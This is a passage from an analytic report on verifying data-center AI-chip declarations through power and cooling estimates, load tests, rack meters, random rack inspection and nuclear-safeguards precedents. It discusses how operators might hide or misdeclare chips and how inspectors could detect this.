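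The first estimate, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues published on September 16, 2025, closely matched what SpaceX told investors months later, that the first cluster had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW. To get from 200 MW of cooling to 110,000 chips, they must have allowed about 1.82 kW per chip. That is reasonable for a GB200 rack but leaves out the network and storage outside it. At 2.18 kW per chip, the same chillers could serve only 92,000. An analyst who already knows roughly how many chips a company plans to install can unintentionally choose the rate that fits. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a July post by Musk, who had been posting about the site, so they may have known the planned number. If they did, their count of chillers only confirmed it.

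Comparing the October figure with the filing would be circular, because Epoch AI calculated the 239 MW from the filing. This is a general problem with using published estimates to check a declaration. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), when the institute knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies the count by the power each chip's server draws. It rightly considers this a more reliable way to estimate power than working from cooling equipment. But if the count came from the operator, the result will agree with the declaration even if the declaration is false.

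Almost half of the June figure depends on chips that were not yet online on June 1, when SpaceX wrote that it expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 chips "once fully operational". Two weeks later Epoch AI counted them as operating because its cooling and turbine estimates suggested that the site could support them. Those estimates can't show that the chips had arrived.

The January estimate is the most convincing of the five. Epoch AI made it from images, published it months before the filing, and used it to contradict the company. The images also led Epoch AI to revise its own forecast. In 2025, when xAI was projecting a construction time of only 12 months, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. After seeing how much cooling the site had in January, it moved the date to May. According to Epoch AI, the site passed a gigawatt between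 April 6 and June 15.

The filing also lists 130 MW of "compute power" for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, or 1.30 kW per chip. This is close to the 1.28 kW per chip at which Nvidia rates its own H100 server. Adding the network and storage would bring that rating to about 1.46 kW. SpaceX's "compute power" therefore most likely means the power of the AI servers alone, as Epoch AI had assumed, which supports the 2.18 kW figure used above.

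A verification body could avoid much of this doubt by having its analysts estimate a site's capacity and file the estimate before the operator submits its declaration. News reports could still influence the analysts, but nobody could adjust the estimate after seeing the declaration.

### Chips waiting for power or work

The most likely innocent reason for a low reading at a new site is that the operator has not finished it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded new capacity coming online at seven sites between October 19 and November 6, 2026. The largest relative jump was at Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses, where a single entry raised the estimate from 25,100 of Google's TPUs and 42 MW to 125,600 TPUs and 210 MW. If the operator had declared all 125,600 on delivery, a few weeks earlier, an inspector would have found the site drawing a fifth of the expected power. The real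 increase was surely more gradual, but the site would still have drawn less power than expected until the work was finished.

Outside estimates can also lag behind an honest operator's reports. Oracle reported the 618 MW at Abilene on September 10, but Epoch AI kept its estimate for the site at 421 MW until October 28, when it raised the figure to 618 MW. Four days later it raised the estimate again, to 824 MW. Anyone who compared Oracle's statement with the published estimate in mid-October would have concluded that the company was overstating its capacity by nearly half.

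Operators sometimes buy chips before they have the power to run them. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that the company is building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online. If the new chips are GB300s, SpaceX's figure of 2.0 kW of server power per chip implies about 1.5 GW of IT power and, with a PUE of 1.2, about 1.8 GW for the facilities. The plant could run only about two thirds of the chips at full power, so the rest would need power from the grid or the company's existing turbines. A declaration of 660,000 chips could therefore be true for months while the metered power matched far fewer.

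Morales's figures also allow a rough check on the chips the company already has. Subtracting the 660,000 still to come from the total of about 1.44 million leaves about 780,000. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites add up to about 670,000. The difference of about 110,000 could be chips that came online after June, chips at another site, chips still waiting for power, or an exaggeration.

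Finished sites can also have idle equipment. In the district around Huawei's Horinger campus, about a quarter of the racks were reportedly not in use. Changes of customer are another likely cause of idle chips. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, and if the chips there sat idle for a few weeks between users, the drop in metered power would look much like a removal of chips.

These explanations are hard to refute when a declaration consists of a single number. They become testable if the operator declares, for each building, how many chips have arrived, how many are in racks with power connected, and when the rest will start. Each building's load should then rise in proportion on roughly the promised date. One missed date means little, because construction in this industry often runs late. A building that still draws almost nothing two or three quarters after its chips arrived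 is worth visiting, particularly if the operator is buying more chips for the same site, since a company seldom has good reason to expand a hall it is leaving idle.

### The right load from weaker chips

A site can also draw the expected power without holding the declared chips. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate of which chips are at Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China.

| Estimate for Huawei Wuhu | Before the revision | After the revision |
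|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,700 Ascend 910C | 83,600 Nvidia H20, 33,300 Ascend 910B, 33,100 Ascend 950PR, 22,800 Ascend 910C |
| Computing capacity | 97,000 H100-equivalents | 53,000 H100-equivalents |
| IT power | 199 MW | 197 MW |

The estimated capacity fell by 45% and the estimated power by 1%. Outside analysts made this correction, and there is no sign that Huawei misstated anything. But if an operator had declared the first list while holding the second, the metered power would have been only about 1% below what the declaration implied.

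A buyer could resell its newest chips and fill the hall with older ones without lowering the power load, and the total number of chips might even rise. For an export-control officer, this substitution matters as much as an empty rack. Power readings can therefore support a declared count only after someone has confirmed the chip type from delivery records or by inspecting the servers.

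## Detecting chips that are present but not declared

Undeclared chips add to a site's load and heat whenever they run, so an inspector looking for them starts with power use beyond what the declared chips would account for. This is harder than detecting that declared chips are missing, because most sites have other equipment that could account for some extra load, and most run well below their peak, so their load could rise without seeming unusual.

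### Unexplained load

A cautious inspector treats power as unexplained only when it exceeds the most that the declared equipment could draw:

unexplained load = measured IT power − IT power of all declared equipment at full load

For the 110,000 GB200 chips in the worked example, the second term is 239 MW. A sustained reading of 270 MW would leave 31 MW unexplained. If undeclared GB200s drew that power, there would be at least 14,000 of them, at 2.18 kW of IT power each.

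The declared chips could account for a reading below 239 MW, but such a reading doesn't rule out undeclared chips, because the declared ones may not be busy. In the extreme case, all 110,000 declared chips are idle and draw 66 MW, and undeclared chips draw the rest.

| Sustained IT power | Unexplained load | Fewest undeclared chips, if chips cause the excess | Most undeclared chips running at full load |
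|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | None | 0 | 52,000 |
| 239 MW | None | 0 | 79,000 |
| 270 MW | 31 MW | 14,000 | 94,000 |

The last column is unrealistic because the operator would have to leave idle a cluster that Epoch AI estimates cost $9.1 billion. At the 60–80% of capacity typical of the sites Epoch AI follows, the example site would still average 48 to 96 MW below its peak, enough to run 22,000 to 44,000 more GB200s at full load.

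A long record also helps less here than it does with missing chips. A missing chip never draws power, so the shortfall exists every hour, including idle hours. Undeclared chips push the load above the declared peak only when they and nearly all the declared chips are busy at once.

Other equipment can also account for power use above what the declared chips need. According to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, servers use about 60% of the electricity in data centers generally and around 75% in large ones built for AI. The worked example is close to the second figure, with AI servers using 210 MW of the facility's 287 MW. An inspector who had only the grid reading of 287 MW and these two percentages would estimate that the servers use between 172 and 215 MW. The 43 MW difference is enough to run 22,500 GB200s.

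A megawatt used by storage or ordinary servers gives the same reading as one used by AI chips, even on a meter at the computers' own supply. Undeclared chips are also hard to detect if they draw little power. Ten thousand idle GB200s would add about 3.4 MW to the example site, or 1.4% of its peak IT power, and chips that are switched off would add nothing.

The timing of a power increase can help narrow down its cause. A lasting 22 MW rise in IT load, with no declared delivery around that date, needs a specific explanation. An operator who had installed 22 MW of storage, for example, could produce the invoices. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share it more readily.

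### How many chips a site could run

An inspector who can't explain the load can at least work out how many chips the site could run at once. The grid connection and on-site generation together set one limit and the cooling equipment sets another, and the lower of the two applies:

most undeclared chips running beside the declared ones = (lower limit − IT power of declared chips) ÷ IT power per chip

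Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that Colossus 2 in Memphis had cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and turbines for about 900 MW. Suppose an operator with the same equipment declared only 220,000 chips, the number in the site's first two clusters, which need 490 MW. The remaining 360 MW of cooling would be enough for 174,000 undeclared chips at 2.07 kW each, the power per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply for the GB300s in the site's later expansion.

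That limit is too low, since Epoch AI estimates that the real site has 220,000 chips beyond the first two clusters. An upper bound has to use the top of the error range. Multiplying the cooling estimate by the usual error factor of 1.4 gives 1,190 MW. The turbines' full rated output in June, 1,445 MW, would support about 1,200 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2. Either limit would allow about 340,000 undeclared chips, about 1.5 times the number the operator declared.

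Spare capacity doesn't lower this bound, since spare chillers can run too, but it makes the excess less suspicious. One spare chiller for every five in use would account for 98 MW of the 360 MW, and building ahead of demand would account for more. In January 2026, Colossus 2 had 350 MW of cooling for 239 MW of chips. The same ratio here would mean about 718 MW of cooling for 490 MW of chips, still 132 MW short of the estimate. But the estimate could be too high by a factor of 1.4, which would more than account for the remaining 132 MW. The inspector would have good reason to ask for the construction schedule, but little basis for an allegation.

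Upper bounds work much better at small sites. Even at 1.37 kW per GB200, the low figure from Meta's racks, and with no power set aside for cooling, a 10 MW connection can run at most 7,300 of them. If the site has no generators of its own, the inspector doesn't need to go inside to dismiss a rumour that 50,000 are running there.

### The wrong chip type

An operator can also understate a site's computing capacity without adding any load, by declaring older chips than it has. The table shows how much computing capacity the same 130 MW of IT power would support at the power-to-capacity ratios of several of Epoch AI's entries.

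| Site whose ratio applies | Chips | H100-equivalents on 130 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B, 910C | 62,000 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | H100 | 94,000 |
| Colossus 1, 2026 | H100, H200, B200 | 106,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | Google TPUs | 109,000 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | B200, B300 | 153,000 |
| Google Omaha, projection for 2028 | Google TPUs, including newer ones | 298,000 |

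If an agreement capped sites at 110,000 H100-equivalents, a 130 MW site with Colossus 1's chips would comply, but one with Colossus 2's chips would exceed the cap by 39% while drawing the same power. The difference in computing per megawatt is larger at Google's Omaha site, where Epoch AI expects the chips to deliver almost three times as much in 2028 as they do now.

A chip count alone might not reveal that an operator had installed more powerful chips than it declared. At the power per chip of the two Memphis sites, 130 MW runs 94,000 H100s or about 60,000 GB200s, and the GB200s together do about 60% more computing. An inspector who expected H100s and only counted the chips would find too few, and might suspect that the operator had sold some. Rack meters would help distinguish the two, because a GB200 rack has about three times the power rating of a rack of four H100 servers.

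### Energy as a measure of computation

Some proposed rules limit the amount of computing, typically by capping the operations in a training run, so researchers have asked whether energy use could reveal that amount directly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argued that an outsider could measure the energy reaching a data center and convert it into a reasonable approximation of the operations performed. They compared this to economists' use of electricity consumption to question China's reported growth, but warned that such coarse measurements might reveal only large violations.

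Baker and colleagues wrote a year later that there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, even with sensors close to it. Utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a program achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the engineering. An H100 server at its full rating draws only five or six times as much power as an idle one, but its useful output can vary by a factor of 90.

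The two positions are closer than they look, because Wasil and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a facility was larger than an agreement allowed. Peak power and a known chip type give a usable answer to that question. Baker and colleagues are right about the amount of work done over a month, and one of them has since helped to measure how large the uncertainty is.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the relation between power and computing:

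power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter records only the energy used, not the number of operations. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia A100 chips, the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that would be consistent with a meter reading, as a share of what the machine could do in the same time. With a perfect meter and a verified number format, that share could be as high as 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

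The 1.16 figure is a theoretical worst case that real programs may never reach. But in an experiment with pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one run did hidden work worth up to 41% of the machine's capacity. If that share carried over to 110,000 chips, it would equal the full-time output of 45,000 of them. Nobody has yet worked out whether it does, since the operator of a large site can also choose how to spread work among machines.

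The worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.059 if the verifier knows the chips' clock speed, re-runs the declared work on similar hardware, and can assume that any hidden work resembles ordinary language-model computation on chips already in use. But Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can yet confirm the clock speed in practice.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the computing a site did with the computing its declared work required. They expect undeclared work to make the declared work seem unnecessarily slow, raise the chips' power use above what the declared work needs, or make the detailed pattern of their power draw look wrong. They describe three ways to do the comparison, all of which require first verifying the declared work, for example by re-running samples of it on trusted chips.

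| Approach | What the verifier measures | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours during which chips were active | The chips' peak speed and a high estimate of the utilization the declared work could reach |
| Estimate operations | Power draw of the chips | Their energy per operation, and a limit on how many operations they may repeat |
| Match signatures | Active hours and the pattern of power draw or data traffic | A recording or model of the pattern each declared job should produce |

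The number of chip-hours a verifier attributes to a declared training run depends on the utilization the verifier assumes. An H100 can do 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2.8 million chip-hours at 50% utilization. A verifier who thought a skilled operator could reach 60% would attribute only 2.3 million chip-hours to the run, leaving 17% unaccounted for even at an honest site. Baker and colleagues suggest helping less efficient operators improve, with compensation if necessary.

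Estimating operations from power has a second difficulty besides the one Kimpson and colleagues measured. During training, chips often repeat calculations because fetching a stored result would take longer. If a declared run needs 10²⁵ distinct operations and the chips performed 1.3 × 10²⁵, the extra 0.3 × 10²⁵ could be repetition or undeclared work. The verifier could forbid repetition, but that would make training considerably less efficient. Serving a model to users doesn't normally involve repeated operations, so the method works better there.

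Signature matching has had the most testing since Baker and colleagues wrote. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power and temperature. Their classifier recognised training with about 98% accuracy overall, but its detection rate fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. The operator's own software reads out these values, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

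Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Their improved detector caught three of four training disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the fourth raised its detection rate to at least 98%. That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because a real operator could try a disguise that nobody had written a rule for.

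Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on the recordings of declared work used to train the detector. The detector may raise alarms almost constantly if one kind of work is missing from them, which at least alerts the verifier to a problem. If the operator has contaminated the recordings, it can raise no alarm while hidden training goes on.

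Both current-probe studies used a single H200 hosted by the same company, and Kimpson ran only one small model, with 168 million parameters. A probe on a declared chip would not detect an undeclared chip in another rack. To find undeclared chips by measuring current, a verifier has to measure upstream of every rack.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea for a whole facility in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated power data. Their method looks for the power pulses of training, which come roughly once a second. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected at least 87% of those runs within a day. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing record of 15-minute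 averages would not work.

A result like this could expose a site that declares only inference but is training on a large undeclared cluster. It wouldn't give the number of chips, and it might miss a small cluster. In the simulation, the main training run made up 90% of the AI load at its peak. The scenarios counted as innocent already contained four small training runs, which together made up 5%. Machines with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector, and the simulation leaves out batteries large enough to flatten the load completely.

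### Mixed sites and many tenants

Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity cover only AI chips, so if a campus also has other computing, an inspector has to determine that load some other way. Suppose a campus has 200 MW of declared AI equipment and 100 MW of ordinary cloud servers, and the inspector knows the cloud load to within 20%. That uncertainty alone is 20 MW either way, enough to run 9,200 GB200s.

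Separate meters for the AI halls would remove most of the problem, if the operator keeps the AI chips apart from other servers. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to keep them in different data centers, because a government might want to cut power to the AI chips in an emergency and would hesitate if hospitals or banks depended on servers in the same building.

AI chips can also do non-AI work, such as scientific simulation, which makes their power use harder to check against declared AI jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move such work to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network so that the usual checks apply. Otherwise the verifier could examine the code, look at how data moves between chips, or develop a separate test for that type of work. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could let the verifier see it.

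Cloud operators don't control their customers' plans. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users of Colossus 2. The owner of such a site can declare its chips without knowing what each customer runs, so having several tenants need not affect a chip count. But the expected load depends on how busy all the customers are, and compute accounting would need a verified declaration from each of them. In buildings where tenants install their own servers, the landlord may not even know which chips are there. Each tenant would then have to declare its own chips and have its power supply metered separately. Otherwise, an inspector who found an excess couldn't tell which tenant caused it.

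Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of the jobs on their chips, listing each job's size, purpose and project. Rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers would be a step towards such a register. But they warn that several entries may be parts of a single large job, and a power meter wouldn't reveal the connection. A cloud company may also have promised its customers confidentiality, so an honest operator could have a legitimate reason to withhold the details that would explain its power use.

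## Settling a mismatch on site

An inspector can seldom confirm or rule out the innocent explanations for a mismatch, such as idle chips or a late delivery, without the operator's help. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an inconclusive finding first ask for clarification, then investigate the site, and use more intrusive methods only if doubt remains. For a disputed chip count, that approach gives five steps, each with a closer view of the site than the one before: a written query, a check of records, a load test, meters on the racks, and a count of the chips in randomly chosen racks.

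### Questions and records

A written query should ask for facts that the inspector can check later: when each batch of chips arrived and started running, which servers are in each hall, which power cap applied, and which machines were out of service on which days. The inspector should ask about outages before revealing when the load was low, because an operator who knows the dates can fit an explanation to them. An answer can correct the inspector's mistakes, such as too high a figure for server power per chip. It isn't proof, but it commits the operator to one account. Baker and colleagues point to arms control, where standing commissions of experts handle such queries so that a question need not be an accusation.

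The next step is to compare the answers with documents. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an auditor could follow a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building through licences, invoices, air waybills and warehouse logs. This trail can show which chips a buyer received and when. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, since documents can be forged, and even a genuine delivery note from last year doesn't show that the chips are still there.

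Official records are also limited. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has the chip quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these show total shipments over time, not a site's current stock. Its general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs. Only data centers in its "validated end user" programme must keep them and report twice a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving national authorities the past few years of sales records from chip makers and distributors to compare with the declared clusters.

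### The load test

Records can't show how many chips work, and ordinary meter readings can't distinguish idle chips from missing ones. A load test avoids both problems by putting the declared chips into states known to the inspector.

Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 eight-chip servers. The server that Newkirk and colleagues measured drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test. If the network and storage draw 14% of the servers' rated power, they add about 1.8 MW. The inspector reads a meter at the output of the uninterruptible power supply, so the reading excludes cooling.

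In the first part of the test, the operator leaves all the declared servers idle and then starts the same agreed benchmark on all of them. The load should rise by 1,250 × (8.4 − 1.8) kW, or 8.25 MW. In the second part, the operator cuts off every declared server at the circuit breaker, because a server shut down by software still draws a little power. The remaining load should be the 1.8 MW of network and storage.

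| Site that declares 10,000 H100s | Declared servers off | Declared servers idle | Benchmark running | Rise from idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly 10,000 | 1.80 MW | 4.05 MW | 12.30 MW | 8.25 MW |
| Has only 8,000 | 1.80 MW | 3.60 MW | 10.20 MW | 6.60 MW |
| Has 2,000 more, running throughout | 3.90 MW | 6.15 MW | 14.40 MW | 8.25 MW |
| Has 2,000 more, switched off for the test | 1.80 MW | 4.05 MW | 12.30 MW | 8.25 MW |

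At the site with 8,000 chips, the rise is 20% short, so a fifth of the declared servers are absent or broken. The inspector can ask to see the broken ones. With the 2.5% error assumed earlier for a load test, the inspector would catch a shortage of about 800 chips 95% of the time.

In the third row, the declared chips behave as expected, but the site still draws 2.1 MW too much when they are off. That is the load of 2,000 undeclared H100s at full power, or of about 9,300 idle ones. The cause might also be harmless, so the operator should switch off the remaining circuits one at a time until the excess disappears, and the inspector should then check what is on that circuit. This tracing matters even when the excess is small. If the network and storage could draw anywhere from 14% to 21% of the servers' rated power, that 0.9 MW range could hide about 850 chips at full load or 4,000 idle ones.

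The last row looks exactly like the first. A load test therefore can't expose undeclared chips that the operator remembers to switch off.

### Why differences are more accurate

Anything that draws the same power before and after the benchmark starts drops out when the inspector subtracts one reading from the other. What is left is:

rise at the meter = number of working servers × (benchmark draw − idle draw) × (1 + c)

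Here c is the extra power that cooling and conversion losses add per unit of IT power. It is close to zero when power is measured at the output of the uninterruptible power supply.

Measuring the rise in power when the chips start a benchmark, rather than taking a single reading, helps most when an inspector has only the grid meter. A single reading of 15 MW there is consistent with 10.7 to 13.5 MW of IT power, since PUE can lie between 1.11 and 1.4. At 1.05 kW per chip, that range covers about 2,700 chips. When the inspector measures the rise instead, the only cooling power that matters is the part that responds to the benchmark. If that part added between 5% and 15% to the rise, the count would be uncertain by about 5% either way, or 500 chips. Cooling also responds more slowly than the chips, so the rise in the first seconds is nearly all IT power.

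Repeatedly switching the chips between idle and benchmark reduces the error from other loads that drift. If the rest of the site varies at random by 0.3 MW between readings, one comparison has an error of about 0.42 MW, or 5% of the expected rise. Averaging sixteen cycles reduces this error to about 1.3%.

Repeating the benchmark does not correct an error in the assumed power draw per server, so the inspector also has to meter a few of the site's own servers while it runs. The measured rise in their power draw replaces the 6.6 kW figure from a laboratory in New York.

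An operator with too few chips could also fake the rise in power. At the site with 8,000 chips, the operator could switch on 1.65 MW of electric heaters together with the benchmark. The benchmark should therefore produce results that the inspector can check, and it should require more work than 8,000 chips could finish in the time. Baker and colleagues give cryptocurrency mining as an example of computing whose output anyone can verify quickly and with near certainty, but mining would be a poor choice here because specialised machines do it with far less power. The site should also be cut off from outside networks during the run so that chips elsewhere can't do part of the work.

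The results can show that the chips are weaker than the declared H100s, because a hall of weaker chips will not finish the work even if it draws the right power. They cannot rule out better chips, since these can finish the work easily and the operator can slow them down to pass for H100s.

### Meters on the racks

Rack meters work in the case where the load test fails, provided they run during ordinary operation. The inspectors add up the readings from all the declared racks and compare the total with the feed to the hall. Suppose that at the 10,000-chip site the declared racks draw 8 MW on a normal day, the network and storage draw 1.8 MW, and the feed shows 11.9 MW. Something else is using the remaining 2.1 MW. If the operator switches it off when the inspectors arrive, the power drawn from the feed falls by more than the power drawn by the declared racks.

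The same meters show which racks are idle or dead, which narrows the search for missing chips. But a heater drawing as much power as a server gives the same reading, and the meters don't cover a rack whose cable bypasses the hall feed. Baker and colleagues suggest taking readings so often, or at such random times, that lowering the load just beforehand becomes impractical.

### Opening racks at random

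Inspectors can see what is in a rack by opening it, and they don't need to open many. If 5% of the declared racks at a large site are false, meaning empty, filled with replicas or holding the wrong chips, the chance that n randomly chosen racks are all genuine is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so opening 59 racks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

A smaller site requires opening slightly fewer racks, because each one is a noticeable share of the total. The 10,000 H100s would fill 313 racks of four servers each.

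| Share of racks that are false | Racks to open, very large site | Racks to open, 313-rack site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 14 |
| 5% | 59 | 53 |
| 1% | 299 | 198 |

The required sample barely grows with the size of the site, so counting suits the largest campuses much better than power readings do. A site with a million GB200s has about 13,900 racks. If 10,000 of the chips were missing and this left 1% of the racks completely empty, opening 299 racks would probably reveal the gap. To detect the same gap with a power meter, the inspector would need a total error of 0.3% or less.

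An operator might spread the shortage evenly across racks so that hall-by-hall metering does not detect it. Inspecting a random sample of racks would reveal it at the first rack opened, because every rack would be missing a server.

Opening 59 racks is enough only if inspectors recognise every false rack they see. If they recognise only half, they have to open 119. After the alleged use of replicas with copied labels in the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking labels and serial-number stickers for tampering and testing that the equipment works. They also recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A stronger test is cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored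 inside it. A replica has no such key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a determined state.

An inspector looking for undeclared chips has to sample from the floor plan, including storerooms and halls that supposedly hold ordinary servers, because a sample of declared racks cannot include a rack that is missing from the list.

Visits take a lot of labour, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and use two substitutes elsewhere. In a video walkthrough, staff carry a camera through the halls while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, partly to defeat AI-generated video. In a return request, the regulator picks serial numbers at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to, for example, an embassy. The sampling arithmetic is the same, so 59 requests would probably expose an operator who had lost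 5% of its chips. A returned chip was probably still in the country, which is what an export-control officer mainly wants to know, but its return doesn't show that it came from the declared building.

### Protecting the meters

These steps are of little use if the operator can alter the readings. Baker and colleagues propose putting the meters in tamper-evident enclosures, inspecting a random sample of them, and watching the equipment with cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

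The operator worries that a meter might contain a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design. The operator could then scan the meters, take some apart and limit what data they can send.

The IAEA has long used instruments that work unattended in other people's buildings. Its monitoring systems sit in tamper-indicating cabinets with their own computer and backup power, and it tests each system for at least 90 days before installing it. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, it often covers a likely removal route with two devices that don't fail in the same way, such as a seal and a camera. The power meter on a hall's feed and the hall's heat meter would make a similar pair, since tampering with one leaves the other intact.

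### The precedent of research reactors

The closest nuclear counterpart of the check is the IAEA's power monitor for research reactors. It measures the temperature and flow of the water in the main cooling loop and calculates the reactor's power and total energy produced. Inspectors can compare these with the operator's declaration. Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, explain that a reactor's capacity to make plutonium rises with its power. A reactor running on natural uranium makes very roughly a gram per megawatt-day, so 25 MW for 330 days would yield about 8 kg, one significant quantity. That is probably why the agency's criteria concentrate on reactors above 25 MW.

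A reactor's total energy output directly limits how much plutonium it could have made. A data center's energy use over the past year doesn't limit its chip count in the same way, because some chips may have sat idle, so the inspector needs the load test.

Operators of data centers and reactors could cheat in similar ways. Many reactors have large safety margins and could run above their rated power, or for more hours than declared. Reid and colleagues therefore want inspectors to know how much heat the cooling system could remove, as well as how much it does remove.

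Part of that knowledge comes from design information verification, in which inspectors compare a nuclear facility with the plans that the state submitted. They visit during construction, when hidden rooms and pipes are easier to find, and the state must update the plans after changes such as an increase in cooling. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centers. Some states with reactors left out hot cells, the shielded rooms in which they could separate plutonium, saying they didn't intend to process nuclear material there. A data center operator could leave out a hall in the same way by calling it ordinary storage, so the plans should cover every room with enough power for a rack.

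When readings and declarations disagree, the IAEA relies on its inspectors' judgement more than on a formula. In the IAEA's *Verifying the Research*, the senior inspector Djamel Tadjer says there is no general checklist for research reactors and that the work is about spotting inconsistencies and knowing which questions to ask. If questions don't settle an ambiguous finding, a common response is to measure the whole stock of nuclear material again, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and costly. The equivalent for a data center is to count every chip.

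This system has a mixed record. Reid and colleagues list six states that the agency's board or others reported to the UN Security Council between 1991 and 2010 for breaking their safeguards agreements. Many of these cases involved research reactors, and inspectors often learned of the misuse long afterwards. The agency had power monitors at only a limited number of high-power reactors and visited some smaller ones less than once a year.

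Reid and colleagues recommend that operators make daily entries in a "mailbox", a system that only the IAEA can open. Each entry would record what the operator did the day before and what it plans for the next day, and inspectors would make unannounced visits to check the entries. At a data center, a mailbox would make the written query much more useful, because an operator who blames a low reading in March on 200 broken servers would need to have logged them in March.

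### What it costs the operator

The load test takes 7 hours and 20 minutes, made up of sixteen 20-minute cycles and two hours with the chips off. For 10,000 chips, that is about 73,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues assume in another calculation, the lost time is worth about $147,000, less than 0.1% of what the chips could earn in a year. The cost is higher if the operator has to interrupt and restart a large training run. Holding the test between runs would avoid this, but an operator who can choose the date also has time to prepare for the test.

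At a very large site, switching 239 MW on and off within seconds could damage generators on the grid, so the operator would have to ramp the load over minutes or test one hall at a time.

Opening racks interrupts much less computing. If each of 59 four-server racks is out of service for four hours, the operator loses about 7,600 chip-hours, worth about $15,000. Return requests are also cheap, according to Avellar and Grunewald, because data centers swap out failed chips anyway. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year.

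The bigger drawback of the later steps is that they can reveal the operator's secrets. A load test reveals the least of the on-site measurements, because the chips run a benchmark that both sides already know instead of the operator's own work. Rack meters in ordinary operation reveal much more. To limit this, the inspector can read the logs on site and store only averages over several minutes, which are enough for the comparison with the hall feed. Baker and colleagues would even let an automatic test report only whether the site passed.

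Inspectors in the halls can see the layout of racks and networks, and perhaps customers' names. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, and the same rule would work here. Serial numbers are easier to protect. The operator can hand over a digital fingerprint of each entry in its list, which hides the serial number but prevents the operator from changing it later, and then reveal only the entries for the racks in the inspector's sample. States may still refuse entry to military sites. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, but that rule would put heavy pressure on a state that is only protecting a legitimate military secret.

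If the count is still in doubt after all this, Baker and colleagues would allow the verifier, in extreme cases, to demand that some or all of the site's chips be turned off while the investigation continues. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe powering off hardware and continuously checking that it stays off, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. A power meter can easily confirm a shutdown, because a hall of switched-off servers draws almost no power. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's pause for 10,000 chips would cost about $3.4 million, more than twenty times the cost of the load test, so an honest operator has a good reason to accept the test first.
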